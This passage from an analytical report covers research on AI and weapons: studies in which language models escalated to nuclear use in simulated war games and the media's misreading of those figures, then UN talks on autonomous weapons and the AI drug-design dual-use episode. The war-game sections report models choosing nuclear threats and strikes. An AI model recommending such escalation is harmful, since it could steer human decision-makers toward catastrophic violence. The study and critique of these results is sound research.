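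The count of games with tactical nuclear use, 20 of 21, may be slightly too high. Payne gave each option a hidden score and counted any option scoring 450 or more as use. But the options scored 850 and 950 are only threats to destroy cities. According to the paper, players made such threats three times without the nuclear use required for full weight in the scoring. If none of those games later included a real strike, the true number would be 17 of 21, or 81 percent. The true number is therefore between 17 and 20, which is still very high.

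The shares for individual models are lower, because a game counts towards the total if either side crosses the line.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Strategic nuclear war occurred three times in the games. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents raised its less extreme choices to the top level.

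### From preprint to headline

Payne released the paper on 17 February 2026 as a preprint, before peer review. The same day he published an essay for general readers, *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), in which he wrote that nuclear use was "near-universal". The essay also wrongly states that opponents backed down 25 percent of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons. In the paper, that figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including signalling. For tactical use and above, the paper gives 18 percent in one place and 14 percent in another.

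*New Scientist* reported that the models seemed willing to use nuclear weapons "without the same reservations humans have", in a passage quoted by Slashdot's *AIs Can't Stop Recommending Nuclear Strikes In War Game Simulations*. Activist media had covered the story by 25 February, and the American news site Axios had by the 26th. The university's press release is dated 27 February, so it did not prompt the earlier coverage.

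Three short quotations show how the claim changed:

- In the paper, Payne wrote that 95 percent of games "involved mutual nuclear signaling".
- The press release, King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), has signalling in its title, but its first sentence describes models "threatening nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios". Further down, it quotes Payne applying the same figure to tactical use.
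- The headline in Common Dreams was "AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time".

The last of these changes the unit being counted as well as the act. A table in Payne's appendix shows 28 occasions when a model chose an action scored at 450 or more before the final turn of a game. Even if both players had also done so on every final turn, the total would be only 70 of about 650 choices, or 11 percent. A low rate per choice can still produce a high rate per game. The average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 choices between them. If each choice independently had a one in ten chance of being nuclear use, about 96 percent of games (1 − 0.9³¹) would include at least one such choice.

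Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* correctly reported the 95 percent figure for nuclear use as a share of games. But it added that all the models used tactical weapons repeatedly in nearly all simulations, although GPT-5.2 reached that level in fewer than two thirds of its games. It also repeated the mistake from Payne's own essay about opponents backing down.

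Other outlets misread different numbers. The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude had advocated nuclear strikes in 64 percent of runs, but Claude reached the level of strategic threats in that share of runs. TechSpot took unintended escalation in 86 percent of games to mean that models had chosen actions beyond what their own reasoning supported. In those games, Payne's program had imposed at least one random accident.

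No humans played the war games, so the *New York Post* headline calling the models "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts" was inaccurate. AI Frontiers calls the headline accurate, though it otherwise thinks the danger is exaggerated. Payne encouraged the comparison by contrasting the models' behaviour with the taboo on nuclear use that has held since 1945, but no national leader has faced a crisis in which escalation automatically wins territory.

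Academic citations can also change how strongly a finding is stated. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) quotes Lamparth and colleagues' finding that models "can be more aggressive" than experts. Payne summarises the same study as finding that the models were "significantly more aggressive".

#### The Stanford brief

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) handled the 2024 study differently. It published a brief in May of that year, about four months after the preprint, with the researchers themselves as the named authors. The main points contain no percentage that journalists could quote in a headline. They state that all five models escalated and that "in some cases" this led to the use of nuclear weapons. The brief advises policymakers to be cautious about proposals to use language models in military and foreign policy decisions.

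The brief is a more careful summary than King's press release, but an official could not do much with it because it doesn't mention a specific office, test or rule. In it, the researchers also conclude that safety training is important, because the version of GPT-4 without it was the most escalatory. They may be right, but the evidence is weak because only one of the five models lacked this training.

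The King's release contains a more practical finding that few headlines mentioned. GPT-5.2 seemed restrained until it faced a deadline, so testing a model in a single scenario may be misleading. A defence ministry's testing office could respond by running every scenario with and without a time limit.

### The specialists' reply

Payne's study reached specialist readers in April, when War on the Rocks published a response, *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026). Ankit Panda studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Andrew Reddie runs a security research lab at Berkeley, and both work with war games. They call the study thoughtful and more careful than the coverage of it, but object to treating it as a war game at all.

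In their view, the purpose of a war game is to learn how people think under pressure. Human players bring professional habits, private beliefs and different attitudes to risk, and explain their reasoning in a discussion afterwards. Games between models, they argue, "provide data on large language models" and not on the people who would handle a real crisis. Payne partly agrees, since he describes his subject as machine psychology. But he also hopes models could become a tool for studying human crises if researchers first establish where models reason like people and where they don't.

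Panda and Reddie were not surprised that the models escalated. The classic books on nuclear strategy, by Thomas Schelling, Herman Kahn and others, are about threats and resolve, and much less writing covers how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on published text therefore learns mostly from the threats.

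Training texts are a plausible explanation, and one later result fits it. Jensen and colleagues report that Touchent found some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. But training texts cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 had the same training in the games it played passively and in those where it launched a nuclear strike.

Panda and Reddie also wrongly credit Payne with the hypothesis that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models escalate. Payne suggests nearly the opposite, that this training restrained GPT-5.2 until a deadline overrode its effect. The Stanford brief also suggests that such training restrains models.

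#### Does the game itself cause the escalation?

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own game and got a different result. In the game, two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a border dispute. In the first version, the models avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

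League and Dawson suggest that the objectives of a game may matter more than any tendency in the models. Payne's rules fit this idea because they reward the side that escalates further. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also let players describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list, and they acknowledge they don't know which difference mattered.

Jensen and colleagues dealt with the problem of small samples by collecting about 380,000 answers from eight models. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied which country was making the decision, and asked each model every question five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's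 ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM. Gemini chose actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

That 1.9 percent does not refute Payne, because it is a share of single answers, while his 95 percent is a share of whole games. Over 31 independent choices, a rate of 1.9 percent would still lead to nuclear use in about 45 percent of games. The benchmark does cast doubt on conclusions from a single run, because all five answers to the same question agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports that results also varied by country, with models choosing a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States.

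The benchmark's multiple-choice questions do not let a crisis develop over time. They have no correct answers, so the results cannot show that 8 percent is better than 23 percent. Scale AI also builds AI systems for the US military, which gives it a commercial interest in how buyers test them.

Leo Keay, a guest contributor to the British defence think tank RUSI, is more hopeful about using models to study real conflicts. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, he writes that the King's scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation. He gave a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, then had it play out conflicts, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, hundreds of times. Nuclear use usually came when one side was about to lose the regional war, and it often stayed limited. Keay reports that exercises with human players led him to similar conclusions. However, he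 gives no figures, and the results may agree partly because the model was given lessons from war games.

### Is this the right danger to study?

An article in AI Frontiers objects that the whole subject draws attention away from likelier dangers. It counts the King's study among "scores" of similar projects, whose funders include the Pentagon, Anthropic and several large foundations. It calls instead for work on three other problems: an AI arms race that makes every country feel less secure, leaders misled by AI-generated falsehoods or faulty analysis, and new weapons that leave less time to decide. The article recommends regulating hypersonic missiles before addressing the risk of a chatbot with launch authority.

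The list of funders shows that the subject is popular, but not that it has taken money or attention from anything else. The article also treats the experiments as studies of machines that decide on nuclear war, but Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." He worries that because armed forces already use models to advise strategists, a model's tendencies could influence the people who make the final decision.

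There is patchy evidence that armed forces use language models in this way. The Stanford brief mentions reports that the US military began evaluating five language models in a simulated conflict in 2023. Axios reports that the US military used Claude in its January 2026 raid on the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, but does not say what for. According to Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*, Tong Zhao, a nuclear security expert at Princeton, said that major powers already use AI in war gaming, but that its role in actual military decisions is uncertain.

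The two sides share a concern about how AI affects human decisions. Slovic and Lin (2026), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could worsen people's blind spots, speed up a crisis and flood leaders with information. AI Frontiers also raises the concern that people will make bad decisions because of AI. Neither Payne's games nor the CSIS benchmark tests this directly. Researchers would need to give some officials a model's advice in a simulated crisis, give others none, and compare their decisions. Officials might ignore a model that recommends nuclear threats in a fifth of cases, making it harmless, or trust a more cautious one so much that it becomes dangerous.

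### Traces in policy

The clearest evidence that these studies have had influence is in the work of other specialists. League and Dawson write that earlier studies had led them to expect escalation, and they raised the stakes when their first game did not produce it. Jensen and colleagues cite both Rivera's study and Payne's and designed their benchmark to cover what such studies had left out. Military officers on fellowships at a research institution reviewed some of the benchmark's scenarios, so at least a few serving officers have worked with this kind of test. This shows that defence specialists think the behaviour of models is worth measuring, but not that they accept the 95 percent figure as a forecast.

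Evidence of influence on government decisions is much weaker. AI Frontiers notes that the wider subject of AI and nuclear weapons has come up at the UN, at summits between the United States and China, and in Congress, but does not link any decision to a war game played by models. Most official promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launch predate Payne's study, and the American, British and French promises of 2022 also predate Rivera's. The Senate committee's ban on AI launch decisions came four months after Payne's study made headlines, but the Stanford brief mentions a 2023 bill with a similar aim, which predates both studies.

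A citation in a hearing, a military manual or a UN working paper would be better evidence of influence than dates. So would a contract requiring a supplier to test a model as Jensen and colleagues recommend, by repeating each question, shuffling the order of the answers and changing the country the model advises. Officials could adopt those tests without deciding whether a game between models is really a war game.

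## How do arms-control negotiations take in technical research?

The main talks on AI weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which bans or regulates weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The convention has 128 parties (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). They decide by consensus, so even if a research finding convinces 127 governments, the remaining one can block a change to the text. A defence ministry, by contrast, can change how it tests a language model without asking any other government.

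### Who speaks and who drafts

Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts has done most of the work on lethal autonomous weapons, usually described as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Many UN expert groups have a fixed number of members, but any party to the convention can take part in this one. Despite the group's name, most speakers are diplomats, military lawyers and defence officials representing their governments. States outside the convention, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaign groups can attend as observers and ask to speak, but they have no say in the group's decisions.

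*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a yearbook chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), describes how the group worked in 2025. The group met for five days in March and five in September. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as states commented on it. Delegates went through the draft section by section and proposed changes.

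Drafts can change quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists three papers from the chair on the opening section and its key terms, dated 3, 4 and 5 September. In 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, the convention's support unit emailed delegates the draft final report on the morning of the day the group began reading it. An outsider who sees a problem in such a draft has a few hours to find a delegate who will raise it. Persuading the chair's team or a friendly delegation some months earlier is much easier.

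As in the American defence bill, technical knowledge matters most in the definitions. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the text to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, because without "identify" it might also cover ordinary guided missiles. Most other states said that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word could make the scope too narrow. An engineer can explain what a missile's seeker does between launch and impact, but that won't settle the argument if, as Bruun and colleagues think, it is really about which weapons each government wants to keep out of any future agreement.

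The word "lethal" caused a similar dispute. Most states wanted to remove it, since a weapon that only wounds people or destroys buildings might otherwise escape the rules. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it. The ICRC suggested keeping the word and adding a sentence saying that weapons without lethal effects are not excluded. This proposal won wide support, including initial support from Israel and the United States. It shows that an outside body can help such talks by finding wording both sides can accept, even when it has no new evidence.

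### Where outsiders get in

Researchers had the most time to speak early on, at the informal meetings of 2014 to 2016, which were largely expert panels. At the first meeting, two roboticists, Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey, debated in front of the delegates whether machines could ever follow the laws of war. There is less time for expert panels once states are drafting. The UN General Assembly brought the format back in May 2025, when 96 states attended two days of informal consultations in New York. Experts gave legal, technical, humanitarian, security and ethical briefings, and delegates questioned them after each one.

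Working papers are a slower route. States submit most of them, and a researcher can help a delegation write one. The ICRC also publishes its own. On 28 August 2026, days before the group's last session, it published one on the elements it considered critical for a legally binding agreement (ICRC, 2026).

The chair can also invite comments. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) describes an online meeting on 28 January 2026 at which in den Bosch briefed observers, including civil society groups, on his latest changes. On 4 March the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots addressed delegates on one section of the draft, paragraph by paragraph, in a statement published as *Box V* (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Campaigners and institutes also hold side events, often at lunchtime, where researchers can show slides to the diplomats who attend.

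Advice to individual delegations is harder to see and probably more important. At the September 2026 session, the American and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Indian news agency IANS's summary of *Washington Post* reporting. A small country may send one diplomat who also covers several other treaties. That diplomat needs technical advice to assess a larger delegation's claim that a requirement is technically impossible.

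Four organisations have done much of this work, and each contributes something different. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is part of the UN but sets its own research programme and relies on voluntary contributions. It explains technical ideas to diplomats without taking a side on a treaty. For example, Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020) distinguishes between meanings of the word "predictable". A system may perform consistently in tests while its individual actions in a new place remain hard to foresee, so two delegates who both demand predictability may want different things.

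The Stockholm institute SIPRI compares governments' positions and looks for practical measures they might share. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, its 2020 joint study with the ICRC, divided human control into limits on the weapon itself, limits on where it operates, and ways for people to supervise it. Diplomats can negotiate a limit on how long a weapon stays active more easily than they can negotiate human control in general.

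The ICRC has a standing that no think tank has, because the Geneva Conventions give it a role in protecting victims of war and governments take its reading of international humanitarian law seriously. In May 2021 it recommended prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. France, Germany and other European states proposed their own two-part approach in 2022, and Bruun and colleagues report growing support for such a structure. But the ICRC wanted to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people. The version now gaining support would prohibit only those that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which states already have to obey, so governments again took the part that constrained them least, as they did with the nuclear pledge.

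The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) was an attempt to build an epistemic community. The German Institute for International and Security Affairs, a Berlin think tank, set it up in 2017 with money from the German foreign ministry. It brought together computer scientists, roboticists, lawyers and ethicists from several countries. In its 2019 report on human control, the panel argued that a commander needs to understand the situation and be able to intervene, and that a weapon's design and the rules for its use must provide for both. Its work gave delegates a common vocabulary, but a sceptical delegation could point out that one of the negotiating governments had funded the panel.

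### The talks from 2013

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots, and a coalition of advocacy groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. That November the CCW's parties agreed to hold an informal meeting on the subject the following spring. Three years of informal meetings led to the expert group, which first met in November 2017.

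By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Governments could accept both principles without changing any weapon. The convention's 2021 review conference agreed on little more than further talks.

In 2023 the group received the clearer task of writing "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" by the end of 2026. States would draft the contents of an agreement before deciding whether it would be binding. Opponents of a treaty could therefore join the drafting without conceding anything, but nobody would know until the end whether the work would lead to a treaty.

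### "Slaughterbots"

In November 2017, during the group's first session, campaigners in Geneva screened a short film called *Slaughterbots*. The Future of Life Institute had made it with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had briefed the CCW's delegates as an invited expert in 2015. The film opens with a fictional product launch, where a salesman presents a palm-sized drone that can recognise a person's face and kill them with a tiny explosive charge. Swarms of the drones then murder politicians and students, and nobody can tell who sent them. At the end, Russell says that the component technologies already exist and that there is still time to stop such weapons. Millions of people watched the film online, far more than have read any working paper.

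Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, attacked the film in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that December. He accepted that small armed drones were a real danger, but he doubted or rejected each assumption that turned them into weapons of mass destruction: that governments would mass-produce them for killing crowds, that no defence would work, and that terrorists would obtain many of them and be able to organise huge coordinated attacks. He also pointed out that a treaty would not stop a terrorist from assembling a drone from commercial parts.

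Russell replied in the same magazine in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. They argued that once armies ordered such drones, arms companies would make them in very large numbers and some would end up in other hands. Universities, they said, lacked the defences that might protect a military base. In their view, a treaty would help by stopping mass production, even if it could not stop hobbyists from building their own.

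The two sides agreed about the drone but disagreed about manufacturing, defence and what a ban would achieve. None of that is in the film, which shows one outcome without indicating how likely it is. A research paper making the same claims would have had to defend each assumption. But without the film, those assumptions might never have been examined so publicly, and the exchange in *IEEE Spectrum* is more useful to a diplomat than either the film or a typical technical paper.

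Later events give some support to both. Russia and Ukraine now make small attack drones in the millions, so cheap mass production proved easier than many people expected in 2017. But people still steer most of these drones, armies use them mainly against other armies, and both countries have worked hard on nets and jamming. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that even activists say drones able to strike independently have appeared only in select instances.

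There is little evidence that the film influenced the negotiations. The states at that first session agreed that humanitarian law applied and that they would meet again in 2018. More of them called for a ban in the following years, but they had many other reasons to, including years of lobbying and the ICRC's advice. A good story can win politicians' interest, as the experiment on American state legislators showed. But lack of interest was never the main obstacle in Geneva, where the states that opposed a treaty had attended the same briefings as its supporters.

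### "Meaningful human control"

The influence of outside papers is easier to trace in the terms negotiators use than in how they vote. Article 36, a small British group that works on weapons law, began calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks in 2013. In later briefings, it argued that hardly anyone accepts a machine using force with no human control at all, or thinks it is enough for a person to press a button whenever a light comes on, without understanding what the computer has found. It concluded that the acceptable minimum must involve more control than pressing the button, and wanted governments to work out how much more.

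Several states were using the phrase "meaningful human control" by the first informal UN meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014. Researchers then tried to define it. In a 2015 paper, Horowitz and Scharre suggested that a person should make an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon, know enough about the target and the weapon to judge whether the attack was lawful, and be trained on a properly tested weapon. In a 2016 briefing, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 asked for technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, accurate information for the user, a chance to intervene in time, and someone to hold accountable.

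The United States preferred the wording of its own 2012 directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment". American officials thought "control" suggested a person directly operating the weapon, whereas a commander may exercise judgement by choosing where and when to launch it. In den Bosch's rolling text contained a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which seems to combine "appropriate" and "judgement" from Washington with "control" from the campaigners.

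The new phrase is vaguer than the old one about whether people must control a weapon directly. In questions reproduced in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked whether the new phrase would allow people to exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target on its own. If so, it would permit weapons that many supporters of "meaningful human control" had wanted to stop.

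What the phrase does in the text has changed as much as the wording.

| Date | Document | Wording | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Article 36's papers | "Meaningful human control" | Asks governments to set a minimum |
| 2019 | Guiding principles | "Human responsibility" | States a shared principle |
| 2023 | Draft treaty protocol from 14 governments | "Meaningful human control" | Treats control as necessary to comply with the law |
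| November 2024 | Rolling text | "Context-appropriate human control and judgement" | Prohibits using weapons that operate without it |
| December 2025 | Rolling text | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Sets a duty, but no clear prohibition |
| September 2026 | Final report | Human control and judgement | Says that compliance with the law requires them |

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* includes the prohibition in its summary of the November 2024 draft. In the version of 18 December 2025 (CCW GGE, 2025), states were to refrain from making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and human judgement and control came in a separate paragraph. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) complained that this version did not make clear that a lack of control should lead to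 a prohibition. It was much less concerned about which phrase states chose, since "the characterization is more important than the specific term".

That seems right. Campaigners lost the word "meaningful", which had never had an agreed definition, but got the idea of human control into every later draft. They also lost the prohibition, which mattered more, within about a year.

States also disagree about what the remaining words mean. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that humanitarian law already requires human control and judgement, at least implicitly. The United States regards them as useful guidance on how to obey the law. When the group dealt with its final report, Turkey stated for the record that the report's references to them create no new legal standard and do not require constant human control, according to a United Nations transcript. Lawyers will be able to cite that statement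 in future to argue that the report changed nothing.

#### Four technical words

Less of the concept's more technical part survived. An earlier rolling text directed states to ensure that the effects of these weapons were adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for them. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch objected that the chair's new draft had dropped this passage. At least some of the language must have returned, because American and Russian diplomats removed "predictable" and "reliable" in September, and references to explainability and traceability were also cut from the final report.

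The four words resemble the list in Roff and Moyes's briefing, and UNIDIR had spent years explaining them, but engineers use such words all the time, so neither may have supplied them. Two of the words, "traceable" and "reliable", are also among the five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. American diplomats were helping to delete from an international text two qualities that their own defence department says it wants. They may have feared that a court or a rival would one day decide what counted as reliable. A lack of technical understanding is unlikely to have been the problem.

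### The autumn of 2026

A majority of states supported the draft at the expert group's last session, but the United States and Russia proposed changes and deletions near the end. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the United States had hardened its position over the previous six months and wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty. Russia, India and Turkey took a similar view. The United States formally asked at least six countries to support its position on the draft.

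On the final day, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document, IANS reports. The UN had switched off its cameras, and civil society observers had been told to leave. The two delegations removed a requirement for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack, and a provision on ethics. References to the design and development of weapons were also removed. This matters to researchers because engineers can do most about reliability before a weapon reaches a soldier, so a text limited to use is less relevant to their work.

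The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of in den Bosch's later remarks to the preparatory committee for the review conference. Campaigners were disappointed, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to start negotiations, up from the 42 parties that made a joint statement in September 2025.

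The review conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Two days later, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC was still urging states to preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase Article 36 had begun using thirteen years earlier. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a set of rules. Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened to their proposal. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and some of what he reports about the closed meetings is corridor talk, but the main outcome he describes matches the Associated Press report that ABC News carried.

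A clear majority backed the plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its main provisions were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday, the treaty's supporters made one concession after another. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected. By 3:30 a.m., delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

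States have therefore agreed to develop an instrument by 2028, but have not agreed whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that it could be seen positively or negatively. Løvold calls it a failure. The decision keeps all the major military powers in the same process, with an instrument to draft. But António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and ThePrint reported that In den Bosch had said in March that this deadline would realistically be missed. The 2028 deadline also looks optimistic on the evidence so far.

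Probably no study would have changed the result that night. Delegates told each other that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Over the previous decade, research had shaped the vocabulary, the two-part structure and some of the definitions, but a government that wanted no treaty could accept or delete all of it.

Supporters could negotiate in another forum. Bruun and colleagues point to the General Assembly, which does not need consensus, and to the treaties on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which states negotiated outside the UN. In December 2025, 164 states voted for a General Assembly resolution that called for the expert group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations", and six voted against. Researchers would probably find a more receptive audience in an alternative forum, but Russia and the United States,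 which both voted against the resolution, could stay away.

### The drug-design company at Spiez

Unlike the CCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty banning chemical weapons, has a Scientific Advisory Board. Its 25 experts serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The chemical-weapons community also has regular contact with scientists through Spiez Convergence, a series of conferences held since 2014 by Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. There, scientists and people from industry tell arms-control specialists about new technology.

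The organisers of the 2021 meeting invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to search for new medicines, to speak about how such tools could be misused. The company's scientists had not seriously considered the question before. While preparing the talk, they found in a computer test that software they had built to avoid toxicity could be used to propose toxic agents. They did not make any of the substances.

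*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a short comment published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022, described the episode. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company wrote it with Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory and Filippa Lentzos, an arms-control scholar at King's College London. Among other things, they proposed ethics training for scientists, a way to report suspected misuse to the authorities, and tighter control over who can use such models.

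In this case, arms-control specialists approached the company with an invitation before it had a result, so it already had an interested audience. Most findings in this field start with researchers, who then look for an official to read them. Without the invitation, the company might never have run the test. Two of the four people who wrote up the result already knew how the chemical-weapons treaty worked.

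The press quickly took up the story, and people argued about whether the comment should have been published. Malicious readers can learn from such a warning that an idea is worth trying. Urbina told *The Verge* that the team had debated the question and decided it was better to get ahead of the problem, since anyone else in the field could have had the same thought. The team also left out details that would have helped someone repeat the work. The argument for publishing is strongest when the general idea is obvious to specialists but the people who could guard against it have not noticed it, as the company itself had not at first. The argument is weaker for publishing the details, which add little to an official's understanding. Researchers who study AI and biological weapons face the same choice about what to publish.

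The risk was also easy to overstate, because someone with a list of molecules on a computer would still have to make the substance, which is difficult, dangerous and, for the known agents and their ingredients, subject to inspection. Known nerve agents are already so deadly that a state or terrorist group has no obvious need for new ones. However, the OPCW's inspectors work partly from lists of known chemicals, which cannot include a substance nobody has thought of. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits any toxic chemical used as a weapon, listed or not, so the gap is more in detection than in law.

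#### The chemical-weapons advisers

The OPCW held a conference on AI in Morocco in October 2024, and in 2025 a temporary working group on AI began work under its Scientific Advisory Board. The group's topics include how AI might help someone make a chemical weapon and how it might help the OPCW's own inspectors and laboratories. Studying weapons risk requires evidence of what a malicious user could really do with a model, whereas judging a tool for inspectors requires evidence of whether it is accurate enough to rely on when accusing a government of breaking a treaty.

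The working group reports to the board, and the board advises the organisation's Director-General, who passes the advice on to member states with a response. This gives findings on AI an established route to governments, without the need for a sympathetic ambassador or a lunchtime event. The advisers can't oblige states to do anything, and the OPCW's members are divided, above all between Russia and the Western countries. But if a delegate in The Hague claims that something is technically impossible, a standing group of scientists is responsible for assessing the claim.

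### Military AI beyond weapons

Armed forces use AI mostly for purposes other than autonomous weapons, such as sorting intelligence, planning operations and suggesting targets to people. For several years no UN process covered these uses. In 2024 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on them. He received 49 submissions, only 31 of them from states and the rest from the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry. In a similar exercise on autonomous weapons, 73 states sent submissions. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have less to say about the wider subject, or at least have less developed positions on it. If so, researchers have a better chance of being heard now than after ministries have settled their positions.

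The General Assembly followed this up with resolution 80/58, adopted on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). It adopted resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command systems, the same day. Resolution 80/58 set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026 and open to states, academics, civil society and companies. The UN's disarmament office was to write a summary for the General Assembly that autumn. The exchanges had no power to make decisions, which is probably why so many governments were willing to let outsiders participate fully.

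The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024 but voted against this one. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation said the text risked starting down the path towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Three days of discussion would fall far short of such a regime. The delegation objected to what might follow, so better evidence about the risks of military AI could even have strengthened its objection.

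The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the resolution. They also began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where governments, armed forces, companies and researchers meet outside the UN. The first, in The Hague in 2023, ended with a general call to action that the United States and China supported. The second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a more detailed "blueprint" that about 60 countries endorsed, but China did not. The third, planned for September 2025, took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed the final declaration. The United States and China did not.

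The falling number of signatures suggests that states become more cautious as the texts become more specific. Research still has a more direct route into REAIM than into the Geneva talks. The 2023 summit created an independent commission to write guidance on military AI, and South Korea launched the commission's report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025 at a UN Security Council debate on AI. Few academic reports are launched so prominently, but the audience was diplomats giving prepared speeches, and the meeting was not meant to produce a decision.

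The same governments are active in several processes. A Dutch ambassador chaired the expert group on autonomous weapons, and the Netherlands co-founded REAIM and co-sponsored resolution 80/58. A researcher trusted by a few officials in The Hague and Seoul can reach several processes at once. This is efficient, but the research that circulates may reflect what those governments find useful.

The UN now also has a scientific body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members early in 2026. Its job is to report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI without telling governments what to do. Its mandate covers only non-military uses, so the negotiators in Geneva can't ask it whether a targeting system is reliable.

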